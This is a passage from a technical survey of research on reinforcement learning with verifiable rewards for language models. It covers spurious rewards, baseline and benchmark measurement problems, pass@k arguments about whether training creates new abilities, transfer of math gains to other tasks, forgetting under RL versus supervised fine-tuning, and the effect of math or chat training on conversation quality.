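Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of an update. Without clipping, random rewards shouldn't teach anything, since on average they push every response up as often as down. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with probability 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, but it can fall to its lower limit of 0.72, below which further penalties have no effect. Its probability tends to drift up because clipping blocks some penalties but no rewards. A token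 with probability 0.01 can reach both limits, so it has no such advantage. Over many updates, the model does more of what it already tended to do.

Before training on spurious rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code and made up the output. Answers with Python were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. The training raised the share with Python to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. Python is only part of the explanation, because rewarding incorrect answers still raised the MATH-500 score when Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from responses containing Python. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a dependable gain.

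Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) holds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its choices. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, where the model almost never wrote code. On math, however, Shao and colleagues found that Llama and OLMo models almost never improved under random or incorrect rewards. The OLMo models improved significantly only when the rewards were based on the answer key.

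### Starting scores that are too low

The starting score of 49.4% is doubtful. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested the same untrained model on MATH-500 with settings tuned for it, and it scored 64.3%. From that baseline, training with random rewards added 6 or 7 points, and rewarding correct answers added about 14. These gains are rough estimates because they combine results from two teams' test set-ups, but they suggest that poor measurement of the starting model explains much of the puzzle.

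Chandak, Goel and Prabhu analysed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including one by Shao and colleagues, and found that most understated the starting model's score. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model did when properly tested.

Base models are easy to underrate because they haven't learned to present an answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that up to about 20% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses on MATH-500 ended in repetition, which can keep the checker from finding the final answer. Putting one worked example in the prompt raised the model's score from 51.0% to 75.4% without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao's team, reports that even a prompt of irrelevant filler text can add 19.4 points. Checkers also reject correct answers. Gupta and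 Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, most often with an unexpected language, format or notation.

Training a model to stop cleanly and box its answer is useful, but a developer could get much of the same benefit from a better prompt.

### Problems the model has already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none of the problem statements. Tu and colleagues found the same pattern when they showed the model 80% of each problem. They also tested factual questions, where the Qwen models had no consistent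 advantage over Llama, so Qwen isn't simply better at completing text.

Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers soon damaged the model. They conclude that memorised test problems are the main reason spurious rewards work.

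The evidence for the leak is strong, but the evidence that it explains the spurious gains is weaker. Long arithmetic problems are not only newer than those in MATH-500 but also a different kind of problem, so a habit that helps with competition problems could fail on them for reasons unrelated to memory. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen still answered correctly after they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't have done by recalling a memorised answer. But when they retold the problems with a different story, the model stopped writing code. It may have memorised a type of solution, which is somewhere between recall and skill.

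### Thirty problems and one run

Many papers report results on AIME, an American mathematics contest whose yearly set has only 30 problems. If a model solves each problem with probability 0.3, the standard deviation of its score in a single run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{30}}\approx 0.084,$$

or 8.4 percentage points. Averaging ten runs cuts this to about 2.6. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across random seeds, and the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes one model whose accuracy on the 2025 problems ranged from 30% to 70%. A single run can't establish a gain of five points on such a test.

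Some published gains disappear with more careful testing. Open-RS3, a small model trained with reinforcement learning, had a reported score of 46.7% on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues got 29.7% over ten runs, hardly more than the 28.7% of the model it was trained from, and Tu and colleagues got 30.9%. But scores don't always fall on re-testing. Tu and colleagues got 51.6% for one model trained with DAPO, compared with a reported 50.0%.

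Other gains are real but narrow. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, Oat-Zero, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning, beat its base model by 15 points on MATH-500 and 7 on AIME 2024, but scored 8.8% on AIME 2025 against the base model's 8.7%. Open Reasoner Zero gained more on AIME 2025, scoring 15.7%, while its base model, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, solved none of the problems.

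### Unequal numbers of attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. Since nobody knows p, researchers usually draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked from the n would include a correct one:

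$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A model with a 25% chance of solving each problem on any attempt has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of 90%. Comparing a trained model's pass@8 with its base model's pass@1 could therefore show a gain of 65 points even if training changed nothing. Tu and colleagues say that such mismatches recur in the literature. One of their examples, a model whose developers averaged its score over 64 runs, is less convincing. Averaging makes a score steadier without raising it, and Tu and colleagues' own test came within 1.3 points of the reported figure.

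### New ability or old?

A gain that passes all these checks could still mean either that training gave the model a new ability or that it made an existing one more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to distinguish between the two. They treat a problem as within the base model's reach if the model can solve it within a few hundred attempts.

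Suppose a base model solves one problem on a two-problem test with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.02. Training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to zero. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) rises from 16% to 45%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this crossing on every math benchmark they tried. Trained models did better at small k, but base models overtook them as k grew. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. However, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions stayed well above its base at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at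 finding solutions it could already produce.

Hochlehnert and colleagues' figures fit this account, although they saw no consistent loss of diversity up to k = 10. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR, a model trained with reinforcement learning, led its starting model by 9.0 points at k = 1 but only 0.2 at k = 10. A model trained by SFT on a stronger model's solutions increased its lead from 5.7 to 13.5 points. Verma cancelled a long training run after a similar test. The base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 19. The one-problem difference is noise, but the trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model couldn't.

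A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer. Tu and colleagues cite work that also requires a valid chain of reasoning and often finds larger gains from RLVR. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to some of the hardest problems it had solved. At least one solution was sound for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and for five of six AIME 2024 problems, but six problems are too few to draw a conclusion about difficult mathematics.

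Another objection is that the training was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues trained for much longer and report strategies that the base model couldn't reach even with extensive sampling. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the benefit appeared on some difficult tasks and levelled off on others. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that progress stalled after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes began to decline.

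Average pass@k can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable, so the total fell. A drop in pass@256 is therefore weaker evidence that training added no new abilities. However, some of the newly solved problems could be due to luck. If a base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 attempts. To show new ability, the gains have to exceed what resampling the base model would produce.

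By late 2026, researchers were increasingly asking under what conditions RLVR adds ability. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) calls the general question of whether it does ill-posed, because the answer depends on what the base model can already reach. In its synthetic experiments, reinforcement learning helped only models that already produced a complete solution sometimes. Some of the others had mastered every step but couldn't combine them. Teaching them to combine steps gave them occasional successes, which reinforcement learning could then build on.

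AI systems also solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026, so they can do more than repeat solutions from their training data. These results don't show which stage of training produced this ability. To credit RLVR, we would need to know how often the base model solves the same problems with the same search and tools. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can help create abilities when developers combine it with search, interaction or new information, and that credit then belongs to the whole system. Yue and colleagues' finding still describes many ordinary training runs on small open models, which provide most of the evidence here.

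### Why a gain drawn from one model may not travel

If training mostly draws out existing habits, its effect depends on which habits pretraining left behind. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the scores of two closely related models both rose by more than 20 points on average, but through opposite changes in behaviour. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better when it wrote Python, and problems on which it switched from ordinary language to Python accounted for 58.3% of its gain. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote Python in 92.2% of its answers before training, but was right 39.9% of the time when it did and 61.5% when it didn't. Problems on which it switched away from Python accounted for 93.9% of its gain.

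In the transport formula, the trait x would have to include such habits and how well each one works, which can't be inferred from a model's family and size. Even if x included all of this, a switch to Python wouldn't be a reason to expect better advice.

Claims that a training method transfers have the same weakness. On a model that gains 21 points from random rewards, almost any reward will look effective, so a new reward's success there is poor evidence that it would work on another model, let alone for teaching values. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including spurious rewards as a control. OLMo2-7B improved less than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it gained significantly only from rewards for correct answers, so its result is the better starting point for asking what transfers.

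## Does training on math improve performance on other tasks?

Two large studies from 2025 reach seemingly opposite conclusions about whether real gains in math carry over to other tasks, though their scores differ much less than their conclusions. Huan and colleagues conclude that models trained on math with reinforcement learning carry their gains to other domains. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, conclude that gains from RLVR generalise inconsistently and can disappear in domains that require a different kind of reasoning.

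### The same problems, two ways of training

Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 math problems, using either reinforcement learning or SFT. The reinforcement learning run used GRPO for 140 steps, with no KL penalty. For SFT, they used solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and filtered out the wrong ones. They trained two SFT variants, with and without a long passage of "thinking" before the answer. The table shows the thinking variant, which was much better at math.

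| Test | Subject | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest math | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Contest math | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| MATH-500 | Contest math | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad math | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
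| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA | Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval | Spotting invented content | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The model learned about the same amount of contest math from reinforcement learning as from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Reinforcement learning raised all 12 scores, while SFT lowered seven of them, including the last four, which Huan and colleagues class as non-reasoning tasks.

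It isn't clear how much ability the SFT model lost, because thinking may have lowered its scores. When asked to write a resignation email, it reasoned about the instructions and fell into a loop of more than 3,000 repetitive tokens. A model that does this will fail a test of following instructions even if it is still able to write the email. With thinking on, the vendor's post-trained version of the same base model scored about as low as the SFT model (2.6 on CoQA, 42.9 on IFEval and 5.5 on HaluEval), but it scored much higher with thinking off (44.1, 90.5 and 70.7). Thinking can't be the whole explanation, though, because the SFT variant without it did almost as badly on all three tests.

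### What the Transferability Index measures

Huan and colleagues summarise each model with a Transferability Index. For each test, they divide the change in score by the starting score to get a relative gain. The index is the average relative gain on a group of tests, as a percentage of the average relative gain on the math tests. If math scores improved, an index of 100 means that scores on the other tests rose by the same proportion on average, and a negative index means that they fell.

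For the reinforcement learning model on the four non-reasoning tests, in the order of the table, the index is

$$100\times\frac{(1.820+0.093+0.012+0.140)/4}{(3.285+3.086+0.454+0.211)/4}\approx 29.3.$$

The 1.820 comes from CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, and it makes up about 88% of the numerator. Without CoQA, the index is about 4.6. IFEval, which changed by less than a point, contributes almost nothing.

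The index for the other reasoning tests has the same weakness. It is about 84, but ACPBench supplies 87% of the numerator, and the index falls to 15 without that test. The base model got only 10.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, probably because it failed to present its choices in the expected form, since blind guessing would usually score higher. Much of the largest relative gain may therefore come from better answer formatting. The first version of the study also reported an average of 60.0 for this model on the other reasoning tests, but its four scores average 51.0, so the individual scores are safer to use.

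The survey's index divides by a model's starting score, so a trivial change can look large when that score is low. The highest index for non-reasoning tasks, 104.5, came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose CoQA score rose from 0.3% to 1.3%. The same model's IFEval score fell from 30.7 to 28.9.

The size of the math gain also distorts the index. On the non-reasoning tests, the SFT variant without thinking lost 45% of its starting score on average and has an index of about −250. The variant with thinking lost more, 65%, but its index is about −41. The first variant's index is six times worse because that variant gained so little on math.

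With CoQA left out, the reinforcement learning model gained an average of 4.0 points on the non-reasoning tests and 26.2 on the math tests. The gain outside math is modest and comes from a single training run.

### What the survey adds

Huan and colleagues also evaluated more than 20 open models that other groups had trained for reasoning, and found that most of those that succeeded at math didn't transfer their gains to other tasks. The paper's first version lists indices for 15 of them. On non-reasoning tasks, all nine SFT models have a negative index and five of the six reinforcement learning models have a positive one. But SFT usually helped with other kinds of reasoning, where eight of the nine models have a positive index.

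However, all six reinforcement learning models began as base models, while seven of the nine SFT models began as models that their vendors had already trained to follow instructions. Those seven therefore had more instruction-following ability to lose. OpenThinker2-7B, for example, fell from 80.0 to 47.7 on IFEval, about the same score as the untuned Qwen2.5-7B base model (47.4). In the controlled experiment, both methods started from the same base model, so it is much better evidence about the methods than the survey is.

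DAPO-Qwen-32B is the exception among the reinforcement learning models. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 10.7 to 57.0, while its IFEval score fell from 83.8 to 59.8. The starting IFEval score is suspiciously high, since the vendor's instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 79.1, but the drop still suggests that reinforcement learning on math doesn't guarantee good performance on other tasks.

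### Gains that reach code but not law or medicine

Hu and colleagues first ran an observational study comparing 18 open models with the models they were trained from. The 16 tests were on math, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers law, finance, medicine and checking claims against tables. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. But eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own domains, and the five trained only on math changed by between −1.3 and +8.4 points outside math.

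Because the 18 models also differed in data, algorithm and starting point, Hu and colleagues trained their own models for comparison. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on a stronger model's reasoning, and trained separate copies on math, code and knowledge-intensive subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. Math training raised math scores by 3.1 points and also improved coding. But the model did notably worse on the knowledge-intensive tests, and its overall accuracy on tests outside math fell by 1.8 points.

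Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the structure of the reasoning. Math and code involve precise syntax and definite logical steps, whereas a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence. This account fits their other results less well, because training on knowledge-intensive problems improved math but lowered scores on knowledge-intensive tests. They suggest that unstructured reasoning includes structured reasoning, and that unstructured tasks have little in common with one another. Both ideas are plausible, but they proposed each one after seeing the result it explains.

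Some of the scores are also too low to be good evidence about reasoning. On PubMedQA, where the answer is yes, no or maybe, one starting model scored 3.3% and the finance model trained from it scored 1.3%.

Hu and colleagues repeated the math training once with a different algorithm, DAPO, and once with a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In all three runs, including the original, the gain on math exceeded the change on other tasks by about 5 points, which they take as evidence that limited transfer is a stable feature of this kind of training. However, performance on other tasks fell by 1.8 and 1.3 points in the two runs on the DeepSeek model and rose by 1.4 points on the Llama model. All three of these changes are statistically significant, but each configuration had only one training run.

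### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what is being compared. Huan and colleagues mainly compare how well reinforcement learning and SFT transfer, while Hu and colleagues compare a trained model with its own starting point. Because SFT lowers the IFEval score by 27 points, a model can do better than SFT and still score below its starting point.

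The starting models also had different amounts of room to improve. Huan and colleagues began with a base model that had received no post-training. Hu and colleagues excluded such models because they wanted ones that could already follow basic instructions. Post-trained models have already made the easy gains that come from learning to finish an answer cleanly.

The two experiments also differed in how much math scores improved. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, scores on the non-reasoning tests other than CoQA rose by about 15% as many points as math scores did. At that ratio, the 3.1-point math gain in Hu and colleagues' small model would have come with a gain of about half a point elsewhere, and a slight loss from some other cause would have hidden it.

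The two studies roughly agree where they tested similar things. Both found that math training helps with programming. Hu and colleagues saw no benefit in medicine, and Huan and colleagues found a gain of only 2.6 points on the healthcare exam. The clearest apparent exception is the GPQA-Diamond score, which rose by 15 points, but that test's physics and chemistry questions often need several steps of calculation.

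Even the "unstructured" tests have answer keys. A legal question with an answer key is closer to math than a request for advice on a question people disagree about, so weak transfer to law gives little reason to expect transfer to values.

### Why reinforcement learning disturbs a model less

Reinforcement learning on math does little to improve performance on distant tasks, but it usually seems to harm that performance less than SFT does. The common explanation is that on-policy training changes the model less, because the model learns from responses it already gives, whereas SFT can train it to produce text it was very unlikely to write.

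Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, illustrate the difference with a small network that looks at handwritten digits. On an even digit, the network is correct if it names any even digit. Suppose that it sees a 4 and answers "4" with probability 0.5, "8" with probability 0.1, and some odd digit the rest of the time. If training keeps only the correct answers and rescales them, the probabilities become 0.83 for "4" and 0.17 for "8". If SFT uses labels that always say "8", the probability of "8" goes to 1. Either way the network is now always right, but the KL divergences from the original are very different:

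$$\log\frac{1}{0.6}\approx 0.51\quad\text{after rescaling},\qquad \log\frac{1}{0.1}\approx 2.30\quad\text{after SFT}.$$

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no policy that is always right is closer to the original policy than the rescaled policy is. They also prove that, under some conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the policy closest to the original among the always-right policies that the model can represent.

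They then tested whether distance predicts forgetting by training the digit network in many ways and measuring how much worse it became at recognising pictures of clothing, which it had learned earlier. A curve based on the KL divergence, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the network's weights accounted for at most 58%. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

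Shenfeld and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions and tool use, with dozens of different settings each for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, scores on six tests of other abilities stayed nearly unchanged. SFT lowered those scores. The difference between the methods was largest for math, where even a small gain from SFT came with a steep drop in the other scores.

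How much a network forgets appears to depend more on how far training moves it from its existing answers than on the training algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to teach the digit network the correct labels closest to its existing answers, and it forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning.

Huan and colleagues report divergences that fit this account. On MATH-500, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after SFT without thinking. On IFEval, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283. They also counted the tokens in each reply that the base model would have ranked differently. The resignation email had 14 such tokens after reinforcement learning and 158 after SFT, partly because the SFT model's reply was far longer.

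*RL's Razor* does not explain why a shift on the new task should disrupt old ones, and it did not test the largest models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the internal circuits of a small model after both kinds of training, and treats output divergence as an incomplete predictor of forgetting. With reinforcement learning, the model kept more of its original circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

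### Does on-policy training deserve the credit?

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, makes wrong answers less likely as well as right ones more likely, and often includes a KL penalty. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested these differences by removing them in turn. Dropping the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare each attempt with its group, reduced the gains on the new task, but forgetting stayed about as low. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method that also used wrong answers behaved much like SFT.

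SFT can have the same advantage. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new solutions at the start of each pass through the data and trained it on the correct ones, the model did as well on the new task as with ordinary SFT and forgot little or nothing. Training on solutions the model had written only once, before training began, did not protect it from forgetting. In the ICML 2026 version of their study, Huan and colleagues similarly conclude that on-policy training is the key to transfer, whether the signal comes from reinforcement learning or supervised learning. The practical advice is therefore to train on the model's own recent work, rather than specifically to use reinforcement learning.

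It is a little surprising that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. Both methods can be described as reducing a KL divergence between the model and a target. As Lambert explains, SFT draws its samples from the target, while reinforcement learning draws them from the model. SFT should therefore encourage the model to cover everything in the target, and reinforcement learning should let it abandon old behaviour for new. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on simple bell curves. A model with one peak forgot slightly more under reinforcement learning than under SFT. A model with two peaks forgot less, because it could move one peak to the new task and leave the other in place. They argue that language models are more like the two-peaked model, since they already have many distinct behaviours.

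Joshi, Srebro and Malach challenged the whole explanation in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026). They suspected that SFT looked destructive because researchers had chosen settings that maximised the new skill. In one tool-use experiment, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT scored 1.0 point lower on the new task but 9.3 points higher on older abilities. Chen and colleagues had seen SFT do the most damage to a Llama model trained on general knowledge questions. When Joshi and colleagues revisited that case with gentler settings, SFT matched GRPO's gain and caused essentially no forgetting.

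This is a serious objection to any single comparison. The first version of Huan and colleagues' study describes only one learning rate for each method, so SFT with a lower learning rate might have preserved much more of the model's ability to follow instructions. The damage can be large under common settings. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT lowered general abilities by 33.2 points on average. Such losses can also hurt math performance, because a model asked to solve a problem using only lowercase letters fails if it can no longer follow that instruction.

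On-policy training still has some advantage despite this objection. Joshi and colleagues found that an on-policy method tolerated a wider range of learning rates than SFT. When they tuned both methods for retention, the on-policy method also gained more on bar exam questions (26.7 points against 23.3) and lost less elsewhere (5.4 against 9.9). Their new task was not math, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained on math with many settings for each method and still found a large gap. On present evidence, on-policy training is a safer default for math, but carefully tuned SFT may come closer to it than most published comparisons suggest.

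### Forgetting less is not gaining

Most of this evidence concerns whether a model keeps its other abilities. Chen and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. Its accuracy on the puzzle rose by 60.4 points, and its average on the other tests rose by 0.5. For a Qwen model, the gains were 29.2 and 0.3 points. SFT on the same puzzle lowered the two models' averages on the other tests by 36.4 and 29.2 points. Reinforcement learning preserved performance on other tasks far better than SFT did, but barely improved it.

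The KL account helps explain this result. If training hardly changes a model's responses to other requests, its performance on them can't get much better or worse. Staying close to the starting model is therefore a reason to expect it to keep its existing abilities, but some other mechanism has to explain any improvement. One candidate is learning to give complete, well-formed answers, which would explain why gains outside math seem larger when training starts from a base model.

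Models aren't guaranteed to keep their general abilities either. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2026) treats this loss as a problem for RLVR itself, and counters it by mixing general tasks back into training and giving more weight to objectives that are lagging. A small average divergence can also hide a large change on a few kinds of request. None of the 12 tests in Huan and colleagues' experiment measures what a model refuses to do.

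How a model behaves before math training matters a great deal to a developer who cares about values. On-policy training on math tends to keep the model close to its starting point, so a model that already gives honest and considerate advice will probably keep most of that behavior. Bad advice will tend to persist for the same reason, and the developer will need some other training to correct it.

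## Does training on math improve open-ended conversation?

Math training adds little on most tasks far from math, but conversation seems to be an exception. Yin and colleagues found that math training with a verifier greatly improved Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, though chat training with a reward model raised it 31.3 points above the math-trained result. That gap could come from the prompts, the reward or both, so they also tested most of the other combinations of the two.

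### Separating the prompts from the reward

Every run used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts. PPO clips its updates as GRPO does, but it compares each attempt's reward with a prediction from a second network, the critic, instead of with the rewards of other attempts at the same prompt. The advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted reward.

The prompts came from three pools. The math pool held competition problems, such as finding the probability that a random arrangement of the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7 makes an odd number. The web pool held questions with reference answers from many subjects, mostly science and engineering. The chat pool held requests without reference answers, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about math or statistics.

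The verifier was a program for math and, for web questions, a small model that compared the final answer with the reference. The alternative in both cases was a reward model. The two math runs used the same problems in the same order, so they differed only in the reward.

Two tests measured conversation, both with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Arena-Hard uses 500 prompts and compares the answers with those of an older GPT-4. Each Arena-Hard pair is judged twice, with the order swapped.

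| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

MATH-500 scores stayed between 77.6 and 81.0 across all eight reinforcement learning runs, including three on mixed prompts. A developer comparing the models' math scores would learn almost nothing about how they converse.

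Training with a verifier can improve conversation, but the gains appear to level off early. In Yin and colleagues' table, math training with a verifier added 25.6 points, compared with 56.9 from chat training, so their conclusion that gains in conversation require a reward model is too strong. A model that another group trained on about 230,000 web questions scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2, while a run on 1,000 chat prompts with the reward model reached 34.8.

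Transfer in the other direction was surprisingly strong. Chat training raised the MATH-500 score almost as much as math training did. Better formatting doesn't explain the gain, because only 1.8% of the base model's answers were sound but badly formatted, and its reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% after either kind of training. But random rewards can also raise math scores on some Qwen models, so the score may simply be easy to raise on the models in this study, which had no random-reward control.

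Other evidence on transfer from chat to math is mixed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on models trained in a sequence of stages, found that RLHF without math or code prompts improved both math and coding, partly by reducing repetition. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, compared chat training with math training on two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. For the version that replied directly, chat training raised the MATH-500 score by 5.8 points and math training raised it by 8.5. For the version that wrote out its thinking first, chat training raised the score by 0.6 points and math training by 5.9.

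### Dividing the 31-point gap

One way to divide the gap is to start from math with a verifier, change the reward, and then change the prompts:

$$(34.3-29.9)+(61.2-34.3)=4.4+26.9=31.3.$$

On this route the prompts seem to matter about six times as much as the reward. A second route goes through the web questions, changing the prompts, then the reward, then the prompts again:

$$(35.1-29.9)+(47.8-35.1)+(61.2-47.8)=5.2+12.7+13.4=31.3.$$

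Now the reward accounts for 12.7 points instead of 4.4. Both figures are correct because the effect of the reward depends on the prompts. A reward model has little basis for preferring one correct solution to a probability problem over another, but two explanations of an economic idea can differ in clarity, completeness and tone. The same interaction appears on Arena-Hard, where changing the reward adds 1.6 points with math prompts and 7.8 with web questions.

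Fully dividing the gap between the effects of the prompts and the reward would also require a run on chat prompts with a verifier, which is impossible without reference answers. If such a run could exist and scored 35, changing the prompts first would add about 5 points, and then changing the reward would add 26. If it scored 50, the prompts would add about 20 points and the reward about 11. The published results are compatible with either score, so no one can say how much of the gap is due to the prompts.

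Some researchers have tried to approximate the missing run by building a checkable reward from a reference reply. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) does this with separate rewards for content and style, using 100,000 open-ended requests paired with responses. A cruder method, BLEUBERI, rewards a reply for sharing wording with the reference. Bhaskar and colleagues compared a BLEUBERI model with their own, which they trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-7B, using chat prompts and a reward model. The BLEUBERI model won 29.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Their own model, which wrote out its thinking before replying, won 54.0%, up from 4.4% for the base. This suggests that chat prompts alone don't produce the full gain. But the two groups used different training set-ups, and the thinking may account for some of the difference.

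The choice of reward model matters too. When Yin and colleagues tried two smaller reward models trained on the same preference data as their original, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell to about 54, but the Arena-Hard score rose slightly. Bhaskar and colleagues found that chat training raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 26.8% to 46.7% with their usual reward model, but only to 30.9% with a weaker one called ArmoRM.

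### How well the pattern replicates

Yin and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on a larger Qwen model and on a small Llama model that its vendor had already trained to follow instructions. These are the AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Starting model | Before training | Math, verifier | Math, reward model | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4.3 | 29.9 | 34.3 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 14.2 | 35.6 | 39.1 | 63.6 |
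| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.8 | 23.3 | 29.9 | 35.1 |

The order is the same for all three models and on Arena-Hard, which is fairly good evidence about the direction of the effects. Their sizes vary much more. On the 8-billion-parameter model, changing the reward added 3.5 points and changing the prompts added 24.5, much as before. On the Llama model, changing the reward added 6.6 points and changing the prompts added 5.2, although on Arena-Hard the prompts still added more (14.5 points, compared with 4.2 for the reward).

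The interaction has less support. Neither replication included web questions with a reward model, so the evidence for it comes from a single base model with one run for each combination. The only configuration trained twice, a mixture of math and chat prompts, scored 52.5 and 54.0. The interaction of 8.3 points is much larger than that 1.5-point difference, but two runs are weak evidence of how much noise there is in the other configurations.

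The 31.3-point gap also depends on when training stopped. After ten of the 15 passes, the chat model led the math model by only 15.4 points. The math model had barely improved since the fifth pass, when it scored 27.2, while the chat model gained 16 points in the last five passes. More chat training might have widened the gap.

### Learning to converse or learning to answer

A base model can do badly in conversation just by failing to end its replies. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of Qwen3-4B-Base's replies hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after math training with a verifier. Judges are unlikely to prefer a reply that is cut off, so part of the rise in win rate must come from the model learning to end its replies.

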